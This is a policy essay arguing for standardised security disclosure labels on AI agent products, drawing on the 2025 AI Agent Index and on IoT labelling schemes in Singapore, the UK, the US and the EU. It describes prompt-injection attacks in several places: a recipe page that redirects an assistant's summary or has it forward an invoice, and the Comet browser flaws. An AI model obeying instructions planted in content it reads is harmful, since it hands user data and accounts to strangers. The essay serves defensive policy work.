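# Security disclosure labels for AI agent products: what they should require

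## AI agent products and what their sellers disclose today

A security disclosure label states a product's security properties in a standard format, so that buyers can read it before paying and compare it with the labels on rival products. Such labels already exist for connected devices like home routers and cameras. There seems to be no general labelling scheme for AI agents yet, although OpenAI labels some features of its own products "Elevated Risk".

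An agent product is software, sold or offered to users, in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A program that logs in to an airline's website with the traveller's account and buys a ticket is an agent product, but a chatbot that only suggests a flight is not. The chatbot's user decides whether to act on the suggestion, whereas an agent may act on a bad output without anyone checking it first. What a label for these products should require depends a good deal on how they work and what their sellers already disclose voluntarily.

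### The parts of an agent product

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Much of the security argument depends on this split between model and scaffolding. A language model takes in and produces text, and cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The scaffolding, which is ordinary software, describes the available tools to the model. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it.

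Most agent products also hold credentials and memory. Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and logged-in browser sessions that let the tools act in the user's name. Memory is whatever the scaffold saves from one session and gives the model in a later one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, treats memory, external tools, external data sources and the agent's privileges as parts of the system alongside the model. The agencies advise organisations never to grant such a system broad or unrestricted access.

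Suppose a consultant installs an AI assistant on a laptop. The assistant reads and sends email, browses the web and runs short programs to analyse spreadsheets. The model runs on the seller's servers, and the scaffold runs on the laptop. The programs run in a container, an environment that has its own files and processes but shares the core of the laptop's operating system. The assistant's credentials are a token for the mailbox and any sessions the consultant has left open in the browser, perhaps including the bank's. Its memory is a file of notes about the consultant's clients and habits.

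If the seller of this example assistant swaps in a better model and changes nothing else, the assistant may become harder to mislead, but anyone who does mislead it still gets access to the mailbox. If the seller instead keeps the old model and removes the ability to send email, the model is as easy to mislead as before, but one route for stolen data is gone. An evaluation of the model alone would detect only the first change. Leon Staufer, who led a survey of thirty agent products called the 2025 AI Agent Index, makes the same point in the University of Cambridge's press release for the survey, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Staufer argues that the behaviour that matters for safety arises from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the underlying model, and that very few developers share evaluations of the whole agent.

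### Prompt injection, sandboxes and containment

Prompt injection is the attack that most clearly separates agents from older software. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, identifies the content to worry about as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, including email from outside and the open web. Most of what an assistant reads when it handles email and browses the web falls into this category.

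The consultant asks the example assistant to summarise a recipe page. One sentence on the page asks any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "tangerine". The browsing tool fetches the page, and the scaffold places its text in the model's input next to the consultant's request, with no dependable barrier between the two. The assistant's summary ends with "tangerine". This is harmless, but someone the consultant never authorised has decided part of what the assistant did.

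Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, relays a finding by the security team at Brave, a browser company, about Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions.

Put a different request in the recipe page, say to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, and the mechanism is unchanged. The harm, if there is any, comes from the rest of the product. The assistant has a tool that sends mail and a token that opens the mailbox, and the mail server receives a properly authenticated request from the consultant's own account. Without the tool or the token the same successful injection would produce at worst a strange summary. (Nor does every loss need an attacker. NIST lists separately the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still behave in ways that threaten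 confidentiality.)

Sellers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, and some publish an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal. Anthropic reports that these rates keep falling but are not zero. Sellers can also have the agent ask permission before it acts, though this is less effective than one might hope. In an engineering post on its own coding agent, Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

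The remaining approach, containment, uses controls outside the model to limit what an agent can read, change or send. One test is whether the limit would still hold if the model did exactly what the attacker wanted. A mail system rule that rejects unknown recipients passes this test, but a written instruction telling the model never to email strangers does not. A common form of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. Containers and virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) are two ways to build one. Another form is egress control, which restricts the data that can leave the agent's environment for an outside network or service. A seller might, for instance, allow connections only to a short list of addresses.

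Suppose the example assistant's container can access only one project folder and connect only to one library of software packages. Code that the model writes then cannot read the consultant's tax returns or upload the folder to a stranger's server. But the mail tool and the browser are outside the container, and both can send data anywhere. The seller could truthfully advertise a sandbox even though it would not protect against the planted request for the invoice.

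### Why buyers cannot judge security before they pay

A week's trial will show the consultant whether the assistant writes good summaries, but it may not show how the assistant handles a hostile page, because it may not encounter one in an ordinary week. Few buyers have the skill to stage an attack themselves, and buyers usually cannot read the code.

The economist George Akerlof described the consequences of this sort of ignorance in a 1970 paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", about used cars whose sellers know their defects and whose buyers do not. A version with agents runs as follows. Half the agents on sale are well contained and half are not, and only the sellers know which. A year's use of a well-contained agent is worth $120 to a buyer and costs its seller $100 to provide. A poorly contained one is worth $60 and costs $40. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, each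 with $20 of gain for buyer and seller to divide. Since they cannot, a buyer will offer no more than the average value:

0.5 × $120 + 0.5 × $60 = $90

That offer is below the $100 it costs to provide a well-contained agent, so the careful sellers withdraw. Buyers then expect only poorly contained agents and offer at most $60, and only those agents remain on sale. The outcome depends on the starting mix. If a share *q* of the agents is well contained, buyers offer 60 + 60*q* dollars, which reaches $100 only when *q* is at least two thirds. Well-contained agents can therefore stay on the market if they make up at least that share at the start, even though buyers can't identify them, but an even split is not enough.

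Buyers would raise their offer for a well-contained agent back towards $120 if they had reason to believe its label, but would still offer $90 if careless sellers could print the same label at no cost. The argument therefore supports disclosure only to the extent that someone can catch false labels.

Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as partial remedies, and a large company with a reputation to lose has some reason to be careful. But reputation works poorly when customers don't learn of the failure, and a consultant whose invoice has gone to a stranger may never find out, let alone trace the loss to a recipe page. Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas a seller who has never paid anyone to attack its agent does not know how well the agent would resist. A disclosure requirement would then have to make the seller produce that information,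 which costs more than revealing it and is arguably the more valuable effect.

### What the sellers of thirty products publish

In its January 2026 request, NIST asked developers about the state of practice in user-facing documentation for agents, but left this question off the shorter list for respondents with little time. The most detailed public evidence comes from an academic study, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records what the developers of thirty prominent agent products had made public by 31 December 2025.

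They began with 95 candidates, which they gathered with the help of AI research tools and checked against other lists. To qualify, a product had to meet four criteria of agency:

- it could work with little oversight;
- it could pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own;
- it could change things in its environment;
- it could handle loosely specified tasks.

The researchers also required each product to be significant, which they judged by search volume or stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, by a developer valuation of at least $1 billion, or by whether the developer had joined certain industry groups and signed certain safety commitments. The product had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable without software engineering skills. Of the thirty products, twelve were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents, and thirteen were platforms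 on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 entries in all. Each handled the same fields for every product, which helps consistency, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used public documents and, where they could, looked at the products' interfaces and demonstrations, but they did not attack or test the products. They also sent the draft entries to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. Just under a quarter of the companies replied, and the developers of only four products sent substantive comments.

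Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the kinds of risk evaluated, internal results, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across thirty products (56%), compared with 227 of the 1,350 entries in the whole Index (about 17%). Sellers disclose much less about safety than about other subjects. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

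The researchers found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9 of the 30 products. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. Eighteen had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only five had no documented compliance standard. Compliance standards such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's information-security controls, can tell a customer something about how the company looks after data, but not which files an agent can open or where it can send them.

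An agent-specific system card is a formal document in which a developer reports on the safety and evaluation of the agent itself. Four products had one: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is uncertain, because elsewhere the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Its sample entry for Claude Code relies on the card for a model, Opus 4.5, and that card has a section on agentic misuse. Either count is well below the thirteen products that, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, operate at frontier levels of autonomy.

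The scarcity matters because most of the developers in the Index build on models made by other companies, from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine of the products let the customer choose among models from different providers. A customer looking for safety evidence may find a thorough document from the model's maker and take it as evidence about the product. Staufer and colleagues warn of this false assurance, and the warning seems justified because the model's maker cannot know which tools and credentials others will attach to it.

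### Three products compared

ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity Comet and HubSpot Breeze Agents come from the Index's three categories, and their sellers disclose very different things.

ChatGPT Agent runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. The user must approve certain steps, such as a purchase, and can take over or stop the agent. These disclosures tell a buyer a fair amount about where the agent runs and what it can reach. But a completed entry may not tell the buyer what they need to know. The third-party testing entry on the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page names one outside firm, SecureBio, which examined biological risks. That testing has no bearing on prompt injection, in which a stranger's web page could redirect the agent.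 For prompt injection, the page lists only OpenAI's own tests on internal datasets.

Comet runs as a browser on the user's machine and carries out tasks with little or no further approval. The United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment for organisations, describes a browser that can read and act across corporate systems and internal portals at the same time. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists "None found" for sandboxing, internal safety results and third-party testing. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself. After Brave reported a flaw in Comet in August 2025, Perplexity announced a fix. Two months later, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave found new ways to attack it through screenshots. The Index is not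 quite consistent about how much control users have. Its Comet entry records that they can pause or stop the agent at any time, whereas its paper describes them as unable to intervene easily until the agent finishes. Perhaps the entry refers to stopping the agent and the paper to steering it, but a buyer would want to know which is meant.

HubSpot, which sells customer-management software to businesses, lets customers assemble Breeze agents from templates. The agents work mainly on internal company databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues call a "natural sandbox". Tool permissions and user roles may limit what an agent can touch, and they count as containment if HubSpot enforces them outside the model, but "sandbox" is a generous term because Staufer and colleagues describe no isolated environment. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example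 when a record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot also reports a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but doesn't give the method or results. Under "Security Controls", its trust page, *Breeze Agents*, lists NIST's AI risk management framework and two checklists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. These are guidance documents rather than controls, and a customer can't learn from the list what the agent can reach.

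OpenAI describes an architecture and a set of tests, Perplexity offers research and a bug bounty, and HubSpot offers certificates, so a buyer would have no common basis for comparing the three.

### What "none found" means

The Index uses "None found" where no public information could be found, and "None" only where something was confirmed not to exist. The 135 empty safety entries therefore do not establish that 135 protections are missing.

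Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch, and the testers managed to extract private email through the assistant. The public could not have known about this third-party testing until Trail of Bits published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* on 20 February 2026, about seven weeks after the Index's cut-off. Perplexity was therefore more careful than its Index entry suggests, and its security lead credits the audit with helping to close the gaps before launch. But Brave still found an injection flaw in the released product in August 2025. A seller can disclose that an agent was tested without disclosing what the testers found or what the seller then fixed.

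Still, buyers at the end of 2025 could not tell an unpublished audit from one that never happened. This is the lemons problem again, and it suggests that a label should not allow blanks. Requiring sellers to write either "no outside test" or the name and date of one would remove an ambiguity that seven researchers could not resolve in several weeks of correspondence.

The counts have other limits. The selection favours large and well-known developers, leaves out agents built for a single field such as law, and relies on documents in English and Mandarin. Some figures also changed between the press release of February 2026 and the revised paper. Empty entries rose from 198 to 227, and products with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. The counts for internal results, outside testing and system cards stayed the same. In mid-2026 the AI Agent Index website still carried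 an "Updated 2025 Edition", with no sign of a 2026 one. Its entries on ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze are therefore current only to 31 December 2025, and the sellers may have changed the products or published more about them since.

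## Choosing the form of the label: lessons from connected devices

Finland began labelling connected devices for security in 2019, and Singapore, Germany and Japan have since opened similar schemes. The United Kingdom requires disclosure by law but has no label, and the United States has spent more than two years preparing a label that no product yet carries. Designers of a label for agents need to choose its form early, because the form limits what buyers can learn from it and determines what evidence sellers must supply.

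### Five forms and how they fail

The simplest form of label is a mark, which shows only that a product met a standard. A buyer can't tell from the mark how far the product exceeds the standard or what the standard leaves out. The consultant's assistant, for example, could qualify for a sandboxing mark even though it can email anyone.

A mark also leaves some of the lemons problem in place. Suppose that only the well-contained agents of the earlier example, worth $120 to a buyer and costing $100 to provide, earn a mark. Buyers can now tell them from the poorly contained ones. Then a seller introduces an agent with still tighter limits, worth $160 and costing $145, which earns the same mark. If the marked agents are an even mixture of the two, a buyer who sees only the mark will offer

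0.5 × $120 + 0.5 × $160 = $140

and the seller of the tighter agent withdraws, although each sale would have produced a gain of $15.

Graded levels would let that seller show a higher grade and charge for it. But a grade needs a single scale, and agents differ in several ways. One assistant may have no way to send email and no record of outside testing, while another sends email freely and has passed a hard test. The scheme's operator has to decide which ranks higher, and buyers who disagree can't recover the facts from the grade.

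A fact panel leaves that decision to the buyer. Like the nutrition table on a food packet, it lists the same properties in the same order for every product, such as which folders the assistant can read and which addresses it can write to. Panels fail when they are too long or too technical to read. A true entry can also mislead a reader who does not know what it leaves out.

A warning covers a single feature and can appear when a user switches that feature on. But people may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. They may also stop reading warnings they see often, as Anthropic's users did with permission prompts.

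Any of these can be combined with a link, usually a QR code, to an online registry. Whoever keeps the registry can correct or withdraw an entry after the sale, which is impossible with a label printed on a box. This works only if buyers follow the link and somebody maintains the entries. An international standard for device labels, ISO/IEC 27404:2025, covers both single marks and graded levels. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity labelling framework for consumer IoT*, it also covers how long a label is valid and how a scheme renews or revokes it.

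### Singapore's four levels

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. To get a label for a smart camera, for example, a company first chooses one of four levels. It declares in writing that the camera meets each requirement and attaches evidence such as screenshots and process charts. An approved laboratory reviews these documents and, at the upper two levels, also tests the product. The company then applies to CSA, which does its own review and awards the label. CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out the requirements, *CLS(IoT) Updates* gives the application fees, and *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* lists the foreign schemes that count towards each level.

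| Level | What the maker must meet | What the laboratory does | Fee (S$) | Foreign equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a way to handle vulnerability reports, software updates | Reviews the papers | 57 | Compliance with UK law |
| 2 | All mandatory provisions of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices | Reviews the papers | 142 | German label |
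| 3 | Level 2, plus secure development practices | Also scans the device's software and mobile app for known flaws and malware | 633 | Finnish label, Korean "Basic" certificate |
| 4 | Level 3 | Also tries to break into the device | 2,347 | Finnish label, through a joint application |

The label shows the level as one to four asterisks, with a registration number. It lasts as long as the maker promises security updates, up to three years. If a product does not meet its maker's declaration, CSA can demand a fix or remove the label, according to its FAQ page, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*.

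The asterisks reflect both how much the maker must do, which increases up to Level 3, and how much independent checking the device gets, which also increases. A buyer might prefer to see the two separately. Nobody outside the company tests the device at Levels 1 and 2, so a camera with four asterisks may be better built than one with two, or its maker may only have paid for the tests.

The requirements for a level can also change. CSA revised Levels 2 and 3 in October 2022, when labels could last up to three years, so two cameras on sale in 2023 with the same two asterisks may have met different requirements. A scheme for agents would probably have to revise its levels more often.

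CSA describes a Level 3 device as likely to resist unskilled attackers who rely on ready-made tools. This is a sensible way to grade a camera, but it would work poorly for agents, because an unskilled attacker can write a prompt injection in one sentence of plain English.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a Singapore label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. CSA's public register, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, held only 516 entries when its newest entry was dated 13 February. The missing labels may have lapsed.

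Neither number is good evidence that makers want labels. Every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1, and the government expects to raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. CSA also waived its application fees for the first year to encourage adoption. The ten newest entries in the register were all routers. Nine of them, all ASUS models, had reached Level 2, so at least one maker goes beyond the legal minimum.

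### Recognition across borders

Agents are usually sold in many countries at once, so their sellers would benefit much from a label that several governments accept. Singapore's grades helped with this, because CSA could match each foreign scheme to the level with similar checks. Finland's label requires tests by an independent laboratory, so CSA pairs it with the two upper levels. Germany's IT Security Label rests on the maker's own declaration, which the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, checks for plausibility, and CSA treats it as equal to Level 2. The German label also has a QR code that links to a BSI page about the product, where the office can post news of vulnerabilities.

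Japan's scheme, JC-STAR, opened in 2025 and also has four levels, with self-declaration at the lower two and outside assessment at the upper two. Product Compliance Institute's *Japan* (2024), which summarises the draft policy, lists government agencies, critical infrastructure providers and local governments, rather than household shoppers, as the first intended users. Singapore and Japan began to recognise each other's labels on 1 June 2026, making Japan Singapore's fifth partner, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*.

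Recognition does not carry over from one partner country to another. A maker that obtains a Singapore label based on a Finnish one cannot use the Singapore label to apply in Germany. This limits the damage if one country checks badly, but makers have to repeat some paperwork.

These arrangements are much easier to negotiate when the schemes share similar requirements, many of which have come from the European device standard. There seems to be no equivalent standard for agent products as a whole, so a grade that one government gave an agent would mean little to another.

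### The UK's disclosure law

The United Kingdom requires disclosure without prescribing a label. Since April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, makers of consumer connectable products have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems, and publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. They must give an end date for that period and state it in terms a reader without technical knowledge can understand. Makers assess their own products and include a statement of compliance with each one. Nobody approves the products in advance, but the regulator can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

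The UK law binds every maker in scope, so there is no voluntary uptake to measure, and a missing disclosure is less ambiguous than a missing voluntary label. A camera without a Finnish label may be insecure, or its maker may never have applied, but a maker that publishes no support period in the UK is breaking the law. The blank safety entries in the AI Agent Index would have been far more informative under a similar rule.

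The UK law doesn't provide a common panel or a central register of support periods, so a shopper comparing four cameras has to look up four makers. Its three requirements also cover very little, and CSA counts compliance with them as equal to the lowest of its own levels.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a pass-or-fail mark for wireless consumer devices, accompanied by a QR code. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, owns the scheme but leaves the daily work to private "label administrators". A maker will have an accredited laboratory test the device together with its mobile app and cloud services, then apply to an administrator for permission to use the mark. The QR code will lead to details such as how long security support lasts and how to set the device up safely.

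How long the mark should last is still in dispute. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a committee of stakeholders recommended renewal every five years to limit the burden on manufacturers, while the FCC's security bureau favours every three years because threats change quickly. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products for children.

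The scheme has had a difficult history. The FCC adopted its framework in March 2024. In December 2024 it chose UL Solutions, a large product-testing company, as lead administrator, and it conditionally approved eleven administrators in all (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window*, 2026). The Biden administration publicly launched the scheme in January 2025.

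News broke in June 2025 that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman under President Trump, had ordered an internal inquiry into UL and other administrators over possible ties to China. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the FCC cited UL's partnership with a Chinese firm and its laboratories in China. Anne Neuberger, a senior cybersecurity official under Biden, objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, also doubted the need for a pause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*.

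UL withdrew on 19 December 2025. In its letter, it mentioned the foundational work it had delivered and "other considerations", but did not name the inquiry. On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices, to take over. FCC staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations at that time, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026).

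No product carries the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark yet. The FCC's August notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), added two more administrators but stated that conditionally approved administrators may not authorise use of the label until they are accredited. Accreditation depends on standards that the FCC had not yet adopted. The law firm Wiley's alert of 30 October, *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, lists the security controls, test methods and public registry among the details left to work out. Public comments on the latest proposals close on 23 December 2026. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, said in October that she hoped to see labelled products within a year, and *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026) gives late 2027 as the FCC's forecast.

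### Depending on one administrator

When UL withdrew as lead administrator, the FCC had about ten other administrators, but none of them could issue a label. They could not gain accreditation without standards and test procedures, which the lead administrator was responsible for recommending. The vacancy therefore held up the whole scheme for nearly four months, and uncertainty about UL's role had arguably held it up for six months before that. Funding may have made the scheme more fragile. The FCC pays none of the lead administrator's costs, so the administrators must share them, and they have no labels to charge for until the scheme opens. One of them, CTIA Certification, had already left in August 2025.

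A deputy lead administrator might not have kept the scheme on schedule, though, because Carr's inquiry also covered other administrators. The scheme depended on a new chairman's goodwill as much as on one company. Singapore's scheme also depends on a single body, CSA, but CSA writes the requirements, awards the labels and keeps the register itself, and a maker dissatisfied with one approved laboratory can go to another.

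A public body should probably own the standard and the registry for an agent label, so that both outlast any contractor. Several interchangeable certifiers should do the rest of the work. Before the scheme opens, it also needs a procedure for when a certifier leaves. The FCC is only now asking for comments on such a procedure for its connected-device label, according to *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026).

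The US mark could not be extended to agents under its present rules, which require a device to emit radio signals and have a sensor or a moving part that interacts with the physical world. The rules also cover the apps and cloud services that the device needs, but they exclude third-party components outside the maker's control. Many agent products run on another company's model and act through other companies' services, so the same exclusion would leave much of their risk off the label.

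### Two layers instead of one

Unlike a pass mark, a label that lists facts requires deciding which ones to print when there are too many to fit. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a Delphi study to make that choice for a connected-device label they published in 2020. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Twenty-two privacy and security experts took part in three rounds, proposing the factors a shopper should know about when comparing devices and judging how important each one was for conveying risk. The researchers put the most important factors on a primary layer, for the package or the top of a web page, and the rest on a secondary layer behind a QR code or link. They also interviewed fifteen owners of connected devices to see whether ordinary buyers understood the label.

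The finished label has 47 attributes, 25 of which directly concern privacy or security, according to *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, a follow-up study by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues. The primary layer includes security updates, access control, the purpose of data collection, and whether the maker shares or sells the data. The secondary layer includes security audits and how long the maker keeps data.

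Forty-seven attributes are a lot, and experts have little reason to keep a list short when anything they add can go in a second layer. A more serious problem for comparing products is that only 14 attributes had a fixed set of possible values, such as "automatic" or "none" for security updates. Buyers can compare these values at a glance, but the other attributes held links, so comparing them means reading each product's linked documents. Emami-Naeini and colleagues also note that experts often perceive risks differently from the public, which is why they went on to test the attributes on consumers.

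NIST wrote *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling of Consumer Software* (2022) in response to a presidential order. The paper recommends a single pass-or-fail label with a link to further details online. The software's provider would support the label with formal statements, called attestations. Some would describe the label itself, such as who makes the claim, which version it covers, its date and how long security updates will continue. In others, the provider would attest that the software was developed securely, has no known vulnerabilities or passwords written into its code, and protects user data. NIST did not run a labelling programme itself and left the details to whoever might run one.

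The descriptive attestations would transfer to agents almost unchanged, and the version and date matter even more for a product that its seller can alter overnight. But NIST wrote its criteria before agent products were on general sale. They cover how a provider builds and maintains software and handles data, and omit the actions the software can take in the user's name, which a buyer of an agent most needs to know.

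### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI already labels some agent features. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, published on 13 February 2026, announced a standard warning for a short list of capabilities in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. These capabilities, most of which connect to a network, carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. A developer who opens the setting that gives Codex internet access sees the label, with an explanation of what would change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

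Internet access exposes the same copy of Codex to many more attackers, and the placement is good because the user learns this while deciding whether to turn the access on. Device schemes offer nothing comparable, because their labels describe the product as it left the factory.

The warning is much less useful for choosing between products. A customer may not see it until after paying, and it does not indicate how large the risk is. OpenAI decides which features carry it and plans to remove it from a feature once the company determines that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. The announcement sets no test or threshold for that decision. The absence of a label on a rival's browser is also uninformative, because the rival never adopted the scheme.

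The label also has contractual consequences that a user could easily miss. According to its help page *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI offers labelled features on an optional, early-access basis, outside the standard representations and warranties for its generally available services. A user who turns on internet access in Codex therefore accepts a security risk and loses some contractual protection.

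The exclusion could make the removal of a label a more credible signal. If removal also restores the warranties, OpenAI has something to lose by removing a label too early. But the exclusion also gives a seller a reason to apply labels too widely and leave them in place. Under a public scheme, disclosing a risk should not by itself release the seller from responsibility for it.

### A form for agent products

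A fact panel with fixed answers, linked to a public registry, seems the best fit for agents. Buyers connect different things to an agent. The consultant may care mostly about the mailbox, while a programmer who runs an agent in an empty virtual machine may care only about network access. A grade would have to average over both concerns, but a panel lets each buyer look up the relevant entry. A panel can also be used before experts agree on a passing standard, because a seller can state where an agent may send data before anyone decides how much data sharing is acceptable.

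The main objection to a panel is that shoppers want an answer at a glance, which is why NIST and the FCC both chose a pass-or-fail label. This objection is strong for a $30 smart plug and may prove strong for agents too. But a pass-or-fail mark needs a minimum standard, and setting one too early for agents could do harm. If the standard required only a sandbox, the consultant's assistant would pass, and its owner might stop worrying about the mail tool. A scheme could add a mark once there are adequate requirements. Reviewers, company security teams and others can also use a panel to compare many products and publish what they find.

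The front of the panel should be short, perhaps eight or ten entries, each with a small set of permitted answers that includes "none" or "not tested". Test reports and technical detail can go on a second layer, as in the Carnegie Mellon design. Warnings in an agent's settings should use the same registry entry as the panel, so a user who turns on internet access sees which answers on the panel will change.

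The registry matters more for agents than for cameras. A Singapore label can stay valid for three years because a camera's hardware stays the same and its functions change slowly, but an agent's seller can add a tool at any time. If the consultant's assistant gains the ability to make payments, a panel written before the change is wrong. Each registry entry therefore needs a date and a product version, and the seller should have to update it before releasing a new tool to customers.

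## Deciding which agent products the law covers: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will soon require the sellers of many agent products to secure them and to tell buyers about their risks. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, together with some of the remote processing they depend on. It applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out. According to its preamble, many products are insecure, and users lack the information to choose secure ones. That lack of information is Akerlof's lemons problem, so anyone designing an agent label should first work out how much of the missing information the Act already supplies.

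The Act entered into force in December 2024, but sellers have had to report certain attacks only since 11 September 2026, and nearly everything else applies from 11 December 2027. No agent product yet has to meet the security requirements or come with the user information described below.

### What a seller must do

Annex I of the Act lists the essential requirements. It does not mention AI, but several of its items bear directly on the consultant's assistant:

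- The product must limit its attack surfaces, which favours fewer tools and narrower tokens.
- It must protect data and commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised. A planted instruction in a recipe page fits this description rather well.
- It must process only the data it needs for its intended purpose. A token that opens the whole mailbox is hard to justify if the assistant needs one folder.
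- It must reduce the impact of an incident, which is the purpose of containment.
- It must record relevant activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out. A consultant with such a record could at least find out that an invoice had left.
- It must let users permanently delete their data and settings, including, presumably, the assistant's memory file.

These requirements apply "where applicable", so the seller carries out a written risk assessment to decide how to meet each one, and must justify leaving any out. The second half of Annex I covers flaws found later. The seller must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, supply security updates (free in most cases), publish information about the flaws it has fixed and give outsiders a way to report new ones. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components.

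Before the sale, the seller carries out a conformity assessment to establish that the product meets the legal requirements. For most products, the seller can do this alone. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. For software, the marking can go on the declaration or on the product's website.

Like any pass-or-fail label, the CE marking doesn't show how the products that carry it differ. An assistant that can write to anyone could carry the same marking as one that can write only to known clients. In most cases, nobody outside the company will have checked either product.

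### What the Act tells users

Annex II lists the information that must accompany a product. Much of it is contact details and instructions, but three items resemble what an agent label would contain.

The seller must describe the product's intended purpose, the security environment the seller provides and the product's security properties. For the example assistant, an honest seller would explain that programs run in a container with access to one project folder, and that the mail tool and the browser are outside the container. But the annex doesn't list the properties a seller must cover. A seller could write "runs in a secure sandbox" and argue that this describes the product's security properties. The Act does require the information to be clear and to allow secure use, which might defeat that argument, but a regulator would have to take up the case.

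The seller must also disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, whether the product is used as intended or misused in a foreseeable way. The assistant's intended use includes reading email from strangers, which is also how an attacker would reach the mail tool. This requirement therefore seems to cover a warning that text in an incoming message can cause the assistant to send mail from the user's account. However, the Act defines a significant cybersecurity risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have severe effects. A reluctant seller whose agent resists most attacks in tests might decide that the likelihood is not high and omit the warning, even though an attacker can send the same message to thousands of users.

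The clearest item is the end date of the support period, during which the seller handles vulnerabilities and supplies security updates. The seller must state at least the month and year. The period must last at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time than that. Lewis Silkin describes the five years as a floor rather than a default, so products with longer lives need longer support. For agents, disputes will probably be about whether the period can be shorter. A seller may argue that nobody will use this year's assistant in 2032. The Act also lets sellers consider the support periods of core components they buy from others, and an agent built on another company's model depends on how long that company maintains the model.

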